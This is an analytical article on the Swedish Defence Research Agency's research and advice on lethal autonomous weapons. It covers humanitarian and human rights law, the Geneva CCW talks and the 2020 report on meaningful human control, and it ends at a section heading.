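# The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) on autonomous weapons, the law of war and arms control

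## FOI, the law of weapons and the Geneva talks up to 2019

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI) is a government agency under Sweden's Ministry of Defence. Its researchers study, among other things, autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree about that definition. Since 2014 they have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Sweden has taken part from the beginning, and FOI's staff have written about these weapons, spoken about them in Geneva and served in groups that advised the Swedish government.

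### The agency and its clients

FOI dates from 2001, when Sweden merged its defence research institute with its aeronautical one. Its work supports both weapons development and arms control. The government set out its task in Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2007). FOI is to carry out research, develop methods and technology, and conduct investigations for the "total defence" (Sweden's military and civil defence together) and in support of disarmament, non-proliferation and international security.

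Clients commission most of FOI's work. Academic Positions' employer profile, *FOI, Swedish Defence Research Agency*, lists the Swedish Armed Forces, the Defence Materiel Administration (which buys their equipment) and the Government Offices among the largest. Since January 2025, a newer instruction, Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2024:1230* (2024), has placed the agency under a board of at most nine members and allowed it to charge fees. The Swedish Government (2026) also assigns it work directly, and has told FOI and two other agencies to lend expertise to a defence innovation function in the Armed Forces. The Armed Forces also commissioned Musco Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), the agency's main study of the subject. FOI's research on weapons therefore takes place close to the people who would use them, though this does not show that clients dictate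 its conclusions.

Readers sometimes confuse FOI with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which is an independent institute, not a government agency. Both receive public money, but their mandates differ because SIPRI has no armed forces to equip. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), and its authors thanked them for supporting independent research and took sole responsibility for the views in it. Still, Martin Hagström of FOI, whose argument about autonomous weapons is discussed below, was one of the study's three peer reviewers.

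### The rules that apply to every weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Österdahl's *Laws on LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems)*, a legal scholar's account of the United Nations talks and the Swedish position, sets out the rules central to the debate. They are all in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military objectives. A gun crew may fire on an ammunition lorry but not on the bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying one parked lorry, for example, does not justify bringing down the block of flats beside it. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take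 all feasible steps to avoid such harm. If a depot stands next to a school, the attack should wait until evening if it can. A further rule protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

Applying these rules requires knowing what is happening at a particular place and time. A soldier with a rifle judges and fires almost at once. If a weapon finds its own target an hour after launch, the commander has to judge in advance, and an empty school may have filled up in the meantime.

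Before any fighting starts, Article 36 of the same protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a navy that wants a new anti-ship missile has to find out whether the seeker can distinguish a warship from a ferry. It may conclude that the missile is lawful to use on the open sea but not outside a busy port.

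Netta Goussac, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told a Geneva audience in 2018 that each state decides for itself how to carry out the review and that few have a procedure for it. Sweden has one of the oldest. Its delegation for the legal review of weapons projects began in 1974, three years before the protocol that made such reviews a treaty duty. *Ett effektivt förbud mot dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen, 2021), a report to the Foreign Ministry's advisory delegation on international law and disarmament, contains a working group's account of the review delegation. The review delegation has been an authority under the Ministry of Defence since 1994 and has at most eight members, with expertise in law, technology, medicine and the use of weapons. In 2021 its members came from two ministries, the Armed Forces, the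 Defence Materiel Administration and FOI. FOI must also notify the delegation of its own weapons projects.

If a project falls short of the law, the delegation must ask whoever submitted it to change the design, consider a different weapons project, restrict the weapon's operational use, or modify the method of warfare. For the imaginary missile, that could mean a better seeker, another missile, a ban on firing it near ports, or a rule that a crew must first identify the ship by eye. Outright rejection is only the most severe outcome. This shaped how Swedish officials thought about autonomy, since whether a weapon is lawful depends largely on the conditions attached to it. The delegation reviews only weapons for Swedish authorities.

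### How the Geneva talks work

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The convention contains only general provisions, while its annexed protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. A 1995 protocol, for example, prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. A rule on LAWS could also take the form of a protocol. Österdahl counted 125 parties to the CCW. They take every decision by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

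The subject reached the CCW from the UN Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, warned in 2013 about robots that would further distance people from decisions to kill. Later that year the CCW parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, the first of them in May 2014. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to every CCW party. About 80 states have attended, and the ICRC, campaigners and academics also follow the sessions. The group cannot adopt a treaty; it reports to the annual meeting of the parties, which also decides by consensus. The group started late. *Keeping Control* (2017), a paper by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that financial problems led to the cancellation of the session planned for August 2017, which left one week in November.

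### Hagström's argument of 2016

Hagström led FOI's research on autonomous systems. Musco Eklund's report cites two of his texts from 2016. The first ("2016 a") is FOI Memo 5676 of 7 April, which he edited. It is titled *Autonom våldsutövning – hot eller möjligheter* ("Autonomous use of force: threat or opportunities"), and its subtitle calls for a structured debate. The second ("2016 b") is his short chapter on the characteristics of autonomous weapon systems in an ICRC volume. In June 2016 he repeated the call for a structured debate in an article for the Swedish website Mänsklig säkerhet. The memo is an FOI publication, while he signed the article in his own name. The account of his reasoning here follows the article.

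Hagström begins with the engineering point that no technical test separates an "automatic" system from an "autonomous" one. People tend to call a single function "automatic" and a combination of such functions "autonomous", so their choice of word depends on how complex the system seems to them. He therefore thinks that anyone is unlikely to define LAWS in technical terms, and that distinguishing LAWS from today's missiles is difficult, if not impossible.

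In *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem*, a May 2020 report to the Foreign Ministry's disarmament delegation, Christer Ahlström traces weapons with autonomous behaviour back to the torpedoes of the late nineteenth century and the crude cruise missiles of the First World War. Homing missiles followed in the 1940s, and more than 40 countries now develop the technology.

Describing machines as deciding, reasoning or judging creates expectations that the machines do not meet. Hagström writes that machines calculate, and that what looks like a decision is the result of a calculation on a quantified model of the surroundings. The choice of words changes the legal question. Österdahl, for instance, describes it as a key issue whether autonomous weapon systems are able to "take into account and apply" the rules of IHL. That wording encourages people to look for a machine that understands proportionality.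 On Hagström's account, no machine applies the law, and the question is whether the person who launched the weapon could foresee what it would hit.

Hagström wants responsibility at the centre of the debate. Hundreds or thousands of people write the code in a highly automated weapon over many years, so nobody can later single out one of them as its designer. The parties must therefore settle in advance how the system should work and in which situations commanders may use it. The commander is legally responsible for its effects. As systems grow more complex, users need to understand more, and Hagström expects a discussion of the necessary understanding, reliability and effects to show which technologies and uses are lawful.

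On 10 April 2018, during the year's first GGE session, Hagström spoke at a SIPRI side event in the Palais des Nations in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's report of the event, *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), he dismissed "AI" and "autonomy" as buzzwords with no meaning for an engineer and explained the idea of a "design space". Ahlström's report illustrates the idea with a modern cruise control, which measures the distance to the car in front and uses a model of how distance, speed, throttle and brakes relate. The system works as intended within the conditions the model covers, but its behaviour becomes unpredictable outside them. Hagström told the meeting that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons, and that reviewers should therefore insist on extensive testing and competent operators.

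This was a talk on the margins, not a presentation to the GGE. Swedish researchers had also spoken at the earlier expert meetings, though they were not always from FOI. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists two speakers from SIPRI but does not list Hagström.

The argument seems right about language and the lack of a technical dividing line, and little in the later debate has undermined it. But the lack of such a line does not rule out regulation. Lawmakers routinely set limits on continuous quantities, as with speed limits, and they could limit how long a weapon may search for targets without defining autonomy. Holding the commander answerable for the effects settles who is to blame, but a commander who cannot foresee what a complex system will do would find that responsibility hard to discharge. Hagström admits that users may struggle to understand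 complex systems, and his remedy is to demand more of them. He leaves open whether there are systems for which no amount of training would be enough. He also says little about the objection to killing on the strength of a sensor reading even when a commander answers for it.

### The working group of 2016

The government's advisers ran into the same difficulties that year. In November 2016, a working group led by Ola Engdahl, then at the Swedish Defence University, delivered a report requested by the disarmament delegation. The group agreed that LAWS were future weapons. Because there was no shared definition, it focused on what to require of weapons in which humans are increasingly removed from the moment of firing.

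Its report set out a case for relying on existing law. IHL already prohibits the use of weapons that cannot meet its requirements, and the Article 36 review exists to deal with new technology. Many weapons in service have autonomous functions, which makes it hard to say where LAWS begin. Automating a function does not in itself breach the rules of distinction, proportionality or precaution, and a highly automated weapon may even make it easier to obey the law.

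The case for new rules began with the assumption in IHL that humans control weapons. If LAWS undermine that assumption, commanders may be unable to use them lawfully. Letting weapons make life-and-death decisions raises ethical questions and could erode respect for human dignity. Governments may also use force more readily if they expect fewer losses on their own side. It is hard to guarantee that a complex weapon will behave predictably in a complex, changing environment, and states have no common guidelines for reviewing such weapons.

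The case for relying on existing law does not address the worry that governments would go to war more easily, because IHL governs conduct in war, not the decision to start one. Its strongest point is the Article 36 review, but the lack of common guidelines weakens it. If every state reviews weapons by its own standard, two states can examine the same weapon and reach opposite results. The group's report noted that common requirements would reduce that risk. The difficulty of drawing a line is an obstacle to a ban, but much less of one to shared standards for reviews.

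The group could not agree on how to deal with LAWS, though later accounts differ on this. Ahlström wrote in a 2020 report that the 2016 group had concluded there was reason to regard LAWS as already well regulated, which makes it sound as if one side had won. The summary in the 2021 report sets out both cases and states that the group reached no common view. It deserves more weight because Engdahl wrote it himself. Ahlström's account of the group's view on definitions is easier to accept. The group held that autonomy is not a single technology, so a definition must start from law and centre on use, control and a transparent chain of responsibility. Hagström had argued something similar a few months earlier, but the resemblance alone does not prove that the group took the idea from him.

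### Sweden's statements and the Red Cross definition

FOI has helped preserve the record of what Sweden said at the meetings between 2014 and 2018. The four Swedish interventions of 2018 are not on the CCW's website, and Musco Eklund worked from her own copies.

In May 2014 Sweden declared that humans should never be "out of the loop" in decisions on the use of force. The phrase is part of a common way of classifying human control over machines. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for human input. With a human "on the loop", it runs by itself while someone watches and can step in. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. In 2015 Sweden added that the necessary degree of human control depends on the context. In April 2018 it told the GGE that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and that armed forces were not seeking them. That August it called a legally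 binding treaty premature, since a ban must define what it prohibits, and preferred to work towards a political declaration.

The 2014 pledge committed Sweden to less than it seemed to. As Musco Eklund points out, it was based on a view of fully autonomous weapons as a technology that lacks human control by definition and that nobody has. Sweden therefore gave up nothing by renouncing them. Read literally, the pledge would also rule out a homing missile that nobody can call back after launch, which Sweden clearly did not intend. The pledge makes sense only if deciding to launch counts as being in the loop, a reading that campaigners for a ban reject.

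On 10 April 2018, the day of Hagström's talk, Sweden objected to the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons, which is based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Sweden said this definition includes weapons that many states have used for decades without raising humanitarian concerns. Hagström's article had made a similar point about missiles, but nothing in the objection is peculiar to FOI. Engdahl's group had also made a similar point, and Russia too was worried about definitions that would include existing systems.

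The ICRC had a legal reason for its definition. *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the ICRC's statement to the first CCW expert meeting, reported on a gathering of experts that the organisation had convened that March. In the ICRC's view, IHL requires people to make "context-specific legal judgements" about each attack, reasonably close to it in time and on assumptions that still hold when the weapon strikes. A weapon may navigate or manage its fuel by itself without affecting those judgements. Once it selects and attacks a target by itself, the user no longer knows exactly what it will hit, or when. The definition therefore focuses on selecting and attacking targets, however simple or sophisticated the machinery.

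The Swedish objection holds against a ban on everything the definition covers, because such a ban would include air defences that protect ships' crews from incoming missiles. But a definition can also identify which weapons need examining and leave the decision about what to forbid to a later step. Norway had shown how these two steps fit together in *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). It told the first meeting that highly automatic weapons already in use stay under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits of space and time. On that view, existing weapons belong in the discussion because they show which limits work.

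Long use does not settle whether a weapon is acceptable. The simplest autonomous function in Ahlström's report is the fuse of an anti-tank mine, and anti-personnel mines had been in service for generations before many states banned them in 1997. The reach of the ICRC's wording also depends on what "select" means. Ahlström describes homing missiles as selecting targets without human involvement once they are in flight, but adds that an operator always picks the target before firing. The Israeli Harpy is a clearer case because it can circle over an area for hours looking for enemy radar stations. A narrower reading of "select" would cover the Harpy and exclude most of the missiles that worried Sweden. The objection is therefore a good reason to word a prohibition carefully, but not to give up the definition.

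### The principles of 2019

The GGE did not resolve the dispute, but during its 2018 and 2019 sessions it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019.

Under the principles, IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS. Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states must keep such weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use complies with the law. The requirement that states review new weapons is taken almost word for word from Article 36. States should consider protection against hacking and the dangers of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and should assess and reduce risks during design and testing. They should also consider how the technology might help them comply with IHL.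 They should not describe it in human terms or let the talks hamper its peaceful uses. Under the last principle, the CCW is an appropriate forum.

Hagström would have welcomed much of this, especially the warning against describing weapons in human terms and the emphasis on responsibility. So would many others, including the United States and Russia, which both held that existing law was enough. The principles are not binding. Because they define neither LAWS nor the human control that lawful use requires, states that wanted a treaty and states that did not could both accept them.

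During those two years Sweden also gave the GGE presentations on existing weapons. The subject suited its case, because delegates who know what is already in service will hesitate over a definition that condemns it. But the weapons in Ahlström's survey, though all automatic, differ greatly in how much is still undecided when they are activated. A ship's automatic gun, once switched on, fires at objects flying towards the ship. A homing artillery shell such as the Franco-Swedish BONUS looks for targets within the area where the crew has aimed it. The Harpy searches for hours. The weapons therefore differ in the kind of target, the size of the area and the length of time for which the commander's judgement has to remain sound.

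## The 2020 FOI report on meaningful human control

In February 2020 FOI published Musco Eklund's study of how much control people need to keep over autonomous weapons. This is usually called "meaningful human control". The non-profit organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, brought the phrase to the first CCW expert meeting in 2014. By 2019 nearly everyone at the Geneva talks agreed that humans must keep some form of control, though several governments preferred other terms. Musco Eklund examined what the participants meant by such control.

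### Standing and method

The report, FOI-R--4928--SE, was Musco Eklund's master's project in law. Hagström, Jessica Appelgren and Tam Beran supervised it at FOI, together with Per Bergling of Umeå University. The Armed Forces were its client, so it carries more weight than an ordinary student thesis, but it does not state the agency's position. Musco Eklund cites Hagström's 2016 texts to support the claims that autonomy is hard to define technically and that machines only calculate, so her agreement with him on these points is not independent and adds little to his case.

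Using material up to November 2019, she first collected what the main participants had said about controlling autonomy in weapons. Four were non-state bodies: the ICRC, Article 36, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (a coalition that wants a ban) and the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an expert group funded by the German foreign ministry. The others were the United States, Russia, the Non-Aligned Movement (which represents many developing countries), the European Union and Sweden. She did not analyse China's position separately. She then identified the requirements that recurred and tested them against human rights law.

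The second step produced seven "key elements". A table in the report, which a Swedish government study later reused, shows how the ICRC, iPRAW, Article 36 and the United States word each element. Only four elements have entries from all four. The other three, context-control, accountability and ethics, have no American entry, although Musco Eklund warns that a missing entry does not prove that a party has not addressed the element. The list therefore records recurring themes rather than terms that everyone has accepted. The United States rejects the phrase "human control" and uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

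### The seven elements and the BONUS shell

Musco Eklund gives the BONUS artillery shell as an example of a weapon that is already in service and uncontroversial. According to the manufacturer's page, BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*, the shell has a range of up to 35 kilometres and releases two submunitions in the air. These search an area of up to 32,000 square metres for armoured vehicles, each seeking its own target. Musco Eklund explains that a submunition detonates if its sensors detect an object that matches its target profile, and otherwise destroys itself. She uses the shell to illustrate context-control and supervision, but the other elements also apply to it. Suppose that a gun crew fires a BONUS shell at a column of enemy armoured vehicles on a country road.

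**Context-control** means limiting the circumstances in which a weapon operates. Users can restrict its task, its target types, the force it applies, how far it moves, and the area and time in which it works. They can also manage the area, for instance by keeping civilians out. The BONUS crew exercises this control before firing by choosing the target area, calculating the trajectory and accounting for the weather. The target profile also limits what the submunitions will attack.

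**Understanding the weapon** means knowing its capabilities and limits, including what it may treat as a target. The crew has to know that the submunitions look for armoured vehicles and that nobody can choose which vehicle in the column they hit, but it does not have to understand the software. Musco Eklund also asks who needs this understanding, because many people usually take part in military decisions. iPRAW and the European Union accept that an organisation can divide the task among its members.

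**Understanding the environment** means knowing what is around the target and how that may change. The crew can meet this requirement when it fires, provided its information is good and recent. If a civilian lorry then pulls up beside the column, the crew's knowledge is out of date.

**Predictability and reliability** are separate qualities. The ICRC defines predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function, and with what effects, in given circumstances. Reliability is how consistently it works as intended. A submunition that always mistook a burnt-out tank for a working one would be predictable to anyone who knew of the fault, but unreliable. Testing can reveal much about both qualities before an army buys the weapon. Musco Eklund suggests that predictability may be the goal that the other elements serve.

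**Supervision and the ability to intervene** require that someone can follow the operation and change or cancel the attack. BONUS fails this requirement because the crew cannot call off the submunitions, even if it sees the lorry arrive.

**Accountability** means that a person answers for the attack. International criminal law ties a commander's responsibility to effective command and control. With BONUS, an identifiable officer orders the crew to fire at a chosen place, which meets the requirement before the shell is fired.

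**Ethical considerations** are the hardest to apply. The ICRC wants people to keep moral responsibility for decisions to use force, and both it and iPRAW appeal to human dignity. The ICRC also invokes the Martens Clause, which protects people under the "principles of humanity" where no specific rule covers them. The officer who chose to attack the column made a moral decision about it, but the men in a particular vehicle die because a sensor reading matched a profile. More facts about the shell would not settle whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on one's view of dignity.

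### Is control before launch enough?

BONUS fails one element outright, and governments and other organisations disagree about how much that matters. The United States holds that people can make the necessary legal judgements before they activate a weapon if it is reliable enough. Russia argues that humans keep control by setting the weapon's functions in advance, and Sweden also told the GGE that control before launch can be sufficient. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does not consider control meaningful if it is exercised only at initial deployment. iPRAW wants operators to be able to override a system at any point, and the Non-Aligned Movement wants direct control "at all times".

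The ICRC uses less absolute wording, asking for enough time to intervene and for the ability to cancel an attack where feasible. Musco Eklund still places the ICRC among the sceptics, because its definition of autonomous weapons is based on uncertainty about targets.

The BONUS example is a strong argument against a duty to keep every weapon under control at all times. Like BONUS, ordinary shells and bullets cannot be called back once fired. BONUS differs because the crew leaves open which vehicle it will hit, though only briefly and within a small area.

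Control before launch is not always enough. A commander who launches a weapon that searches for hours, as the Harpy does, can take the same steps, but the knowledge behind them will become outdated. The danger would be greater if the target profile covered lorries, which civilians also drive. BONUS is tolerable without supervision because its other limits are tight. Musco Eklund raises the possibility that context-control could make later intervention unnecessary, at least in some environments, but she leaves the question open. If it can, her seven elements are not a checklist, and any rule based on them must specify how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

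Four months later, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by SIPRI and the ICRC, took up this idea of compensation. It proposed controls on a weapon's parameters, such as its types of target, and on the environment of use, to reduce or compensate for unpredictability. Both fall within what Musco Eklund calls context-control. The idea therefore appeals both to those who want new limits and to governments defending weapons they already own.

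### What the right to life adds

The CCW covers only armed conflict, so the definitions that Musco Eklund collected in Geneva mostly concern IHL. In her fourth chapter, she discusses human rights law, which applies at all times. It governs the police, as well as soldiers on operations that do not amount to armed conflict. During a war the right to life still applies, but IHL, as the more specialised law, determines which killings are arbitrary.

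Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a much stricter test than IHL. Outside lawful acts of war, a state may use lethal force only if it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape from lawful detention, or to quell a riot or insurrection. The force must also be strictly proportionate to that aim, whereas the IHL rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

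Musco Eklund derives further elements of control from the case law. States need national rules on when their agents may use force, people have to assess necessity and proportionality, and investigators must be able to establish what happened. The court had not ruled on autonomous weapons, so she reasons from cases about guns, mines and air raids. She warns that comparing autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons understates what is new about them, and that comparing them with soldiers treats them too much like people.

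Her most striking case concerns the border between East and West Germany. East Germany had lined it with anti-personnel mines and "automatic-fire systems", which were fragmentation mines mounted on the fence and set off by trip-wires. After reunification, German courts convicted three former leaders over the deaths of people who had tried to cross. The leaders complained that their punishment breached Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids punishment without law, because East German law had permitted the border regime. In March 2001 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany*, unanimously rejected the complaint. It held that the orders to "annihilate" border violators and the devices, because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution. They also breached its international obligations,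 including its duty to respect the right to life.

Musco Eklund concludes that a state may not automate killing without someone assessing whether force is necessary in the individual case. That is a sensible reading of Article 2, but the judgment only partly supports it. The European Court of Human Rights condemned the devices together with the orders to the guards, which remained in force after the devices went out of use in about 1984. The people who died were unarmed and threatened nobody, so even a guard who thought carefully before every shot would have had no lawful reason to fire. The case does not show how the court would treat an automatic weapon where some force was justified.

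*McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) bears more directly on control before launch. British soldiers shot suspected members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to set off a bomb. The suspects were unarmed and there was no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but it found a violation because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly. Musco Eklund infers that what people do before they launch a weapon matters legally.

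The same case also shows the limits of control before launch. An honest belief must be reasonable in the circumstances at the relevant time, and someone who launched a weapon an hour ago may have no belief about the person it is about to kill. Musco Eklund thinks this defence would fail unless an operator could supervise the weapon closely enough to form such a belief. Under human rights law, then, she comes close to requiring supervision after launch, the one element that BONUS lacks.

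Context-control must also meet a stricter standard here. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), the authorities had surrounded a minefield with two rows of barbed wire, put up warning signs and informed the villagers. The court found this insufficient because villagers used the land as pasture and children went there. A geographic limit may therefore be inadequate if it doesn't account for who uses the land.

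The duty to investigate requires a state to be able to find out whether the use of force was justified and who was responsible. Investigators may be unable to do this if a weapon relies on machine learning that nobody can explain. When only the authorities know the facts, the court has put the burden of explaining a death on the state.

Finally, users have to know which body of law applies. Suppose that the armoured vehicles on the country road belong to mutineers in a crisis that has not become an armed conflict. The crew can take the same precautions as before, but it must now show that killing the people inside is absolutely necessary, which it cannot check once the shell is in the air. A shot that may be lawful in war would be very hard to justify here. Musco Eklund thinks that Article 2 narrows the scope for autonomous targeting without excluding it. Her analysis is necessarily tentative,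 because no case has addressed the question, but it exposes a weakness in definitions of control that assume a war.

### Was the concept too vague to regulate?

Musco Eklund concluded that any regulation "would be premature at this point", though she did not rule out a need for new rules later. The participants agreed on words such as "predictability" and "understanding" but not on what they required. If a treaty required humans to understand their weapons, each state could decide what counted as understanding. A more precise treaty would attract fewer parties, and states outside it could keep using the weapons. She preferred to rely on existing law, which binds those states too.

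Musco Eklund anticipates the objection that existing law also uses open terms, and gives "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" as examples. Proportionality is another, since it forbids "excessive" harm to civilians without saying how much is excessive, and commanders still have to apply it. She replies that these are general principles for all weapons, whereas meaningful human control is an undefined term that would restrict one category of weapon, which nobody has managed to define either.

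This is a good argument against banning all weapons that lack meaningful human control, because a state could declare that its own weapons had enough of it. The argument is weaker against a duty on users. A treaty could require anyone who uses a weapon that selects targets after activation to limit its area, duration and targets, so that the commander can foresee the effects. Such a duty would not require defining autonomy first. Musco Eklund describes a November 2019 proposal by Article 36 that combined prohibitions with positive duties. Her complaint that states could interpret such duties as they liked applies equally to the existing rules she would rather rely on.

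Armed forces have decades of practice in applying proportionality. A new rule would lack that advantage, so it would need some more precise content from the start. Context-control is the best candidate, since negotiators can express an area in square metres and the length of a search in minutes, but have no comparable measure for "understanding".

Later work supports her description of the disagreement more than her remedy. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac 2023), a SIPRI study funded by the British foreign ministry, examines what existing IHL permits, prohibits and requires. It does not cover human rights law. It draws on submissions to the GGE and on a workshop with 27 legal experts, including Engdahl, who had led the Swedish working group of 2016.

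States agreed that people may rely on autonomous functions to some extent when they apply IHL, but they did not agree on the limit. The law sets no minimum level of predictability and no maximum failure rate. Everyone at the workshop accepted that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves, would be unlawful, but they agreed on little beyond such extreme cases.

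The experts even disagreed about the rule that an attack must be directed at a "specific military objective". Some thought a class of targets, such as tanks, could be specific enough, while others insisted on one particular target. A crew firing the BONUS shell knows the class of target and the area but not which vehicle the shell will attack, so the stricter reading would cast doubt on the legality of using a shell that Sweden, Finland, Norway, France and the United States own.

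A similar dispute concerned what counts as one attack. The United States holds that a single firing may be only part of an attack, whereas some participants said that every shot is a separate attack. Each attack needs its own legal assessment, so a weapon that strikes five times in an afternoon might require one assessment or five, depending on the definition.

States also still disagreed over control before launch. Several held that the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful requires human judgement while the weapon is operating. Germany argued that human intervention is not always necessary if users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully. It added that a weapon may also deactivate itself. BONUS already does something similar by self-destructing when it finds no target, but this does not protect people near a target it does find,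 such as the driver of a lorry parked beside a tank.

Musco Eklund had found the central terms unsettled in the FOI report, and three years later they still were. But the uncertainty was in existing law too, so relying on that law would not remove it. Bruun and colleagues reported that some see the openness of the rules as useful flexibility, while others see it as a reason to clarify them or add new ones. They recommended that states compare their interpretations in concrete scenarios that specify the weapon, target and setting. Musco Eklund's elements also need such scenarios, because nobody can say whether "sufficient time" to intervene is ten seconds or ten minutes without knowing what the weapon is searching for and who else is there.

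## FOI staff in the Swedish government's working groups, 2019–2021

In August 2018 Sweden told the GGE that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature. By the time Musco Eklund reached a similar conclusion in her FOI report, the Swedish government had adopted the aim of "an effective ban" on LAWS that are incompatible with international law. From October 2019 two working groups, both with members from FOI, advised the government on how best to pursue that aim.

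### The aim and its two conditions

The campaign for a ban began outside FOI. In the 2018–19 parliamentary session, Ling and other members of the Green Party, the junior partner in the government, proposed in *Förbud mot autonoma vapensystem* that parliament support an international ban. On 7 October 2019 the Foreign Ministry's advisory delegation on international law and disarmament set up the first working group. Three weeks later Linde (2019), then foreign minister, told the Nordic Council that the group's job was to find the most effective way of stopping lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The government announced this aim to parliament in its foreign policy statement of February 2020.

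Linde's remark to the Nordic Council covered all LAWS, but the official aim covered only those incompatible with international law. Existing law forbids soldiers to use a weapon that cannot be aimed at a military objective, so a ban only on using unlawful weapons would add little. As Österdahl points out, Sweden sought to prohibit the weapons themselves as well as their use. Such a ban could stop a state from building or storing them. It would also have to specify which weapons are unlawful, because otherwise every government could support the ban and declare that its own weapons fell outside it.

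The other condition, that the ban be "effective", caused more trouble. Neither group's members could agree on what it meant.

### Ahlström's study of May 2020

Christer Ahlström, director of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, chaired the first group, which had 13 listed members including him. Three came from FOI: Hagström, Jessica Appelgren and Tam Beran, the same three people who had supervised Musco Eklund's report at the agency. The others came from the foreign and defence ministries, the Armed Forces, SIPRI, the Swedish Red Cross and the Swedish section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The group met six times but did not agree on the text, so Ahlström delivered it in his name alone.

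The technical chapter starts from an idea Hagström had explained in Geneva in 2018, that a system is predictable only within its "design space", the conditions it was designed for. Ahlström concludes that armed forces have to control the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. He compares autonomous weapons with early artillery. People once thought it unethical to fire at targets the gunners could not see. Armies made the practice acceptable by developing methods for locating and identifying targets and for working out the consequences before firing.

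The comparison shows that procedures can make up for a crew's inability to see the target, but they give less assurance about a weapon that searches for hours than about a shell that flies for about a minute.

The chapter also gives a military reason for caution. Sweden would probably need autonomous functions against a numerically superior attacker, and a rule adopted now would restrict capabilities whose value nobody can yet assess.

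In the legal chapters, Ahlström recalls a 1907 treaty on automatic sea mines. The negotiating states thought mines were too widespread to ban, but they agreed on limits. An unanchored contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it, and a torpedo had to become harmless if it missed. These weapons could not distinguish a warship from a ferry, and the states wrote the rules without having to define autonomy. The rules are a better precedent for limiting how long a weapon may search than anything the Geneva talks had produced by 2020.

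Ahlström then sets out three views of existing law. The first is that it is sufficient and states only need to apply it, chiefly through Article 36 reviews. The second is that it is sufficient in all essentials but needs authoritative interpretation on some points, such as how much human control it requires. The third is that autonomous weapons are so different from earlier ones that they require new law.

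He recommends that Sweden treat existing law as sufficient in all essentials. His main reason is political. Russia, the United States and China led the development of military autonomy and saw no need for new rules, so a treaty would probably not bind them. He considers it riskiest to declare existing law insufficient when there is little prospect of replacing it. This argument is serious because a government that says the law has a gap gives others an excuse to act as though no law applied, and may then fail to get the treaty that would fill the gap.

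Ahlström makes four proposals:

- Sweden should promote a consensus document in the CCW that interprets what sufficient human control means.
- It should support expert work on the legal, technical and military questions, for example through FOI and SIPRI, and host international panels or conferences.
- It should consult closely with like-minded states in the European Union, the Nordic region and the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of governments.
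- As a later step, it should propose a preventive ban in the CCW on using fully autonomous anti-personnel weapons that cannot respect the principle of distinction.

The proposed ban is narrow and would most likely apply to sentry guns. It would not cover BONUS, the Harpy or anti-ship missiles, which target vehicles, radars and ships. Several states have developed sentry guns that can detect, aim at and fire on people approaching a border, though according to Ahlström they were using them only under remote human control. He adds that a fully autonomous sentry gun unable to tell soldiers from civilians would be indiscriminate unless its users took special precautions. An army might claim that a fence and warning signs were sufficient precautions. The European Court of Human Rights had found similar measures around a Turkish minefield inadequate, although it was applying human rights law.

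The study is not entirely consistent about whether new rules are needed. In one passage Ahlström calls the Article 36 review fully sufficient to deal with LAWS, which would make his proposed ban unnecessary. The ban is easier to defend if it is meant to make an existing prohibition explicit before anyone deploys such a gun.

### The Walder group and Hagström's section

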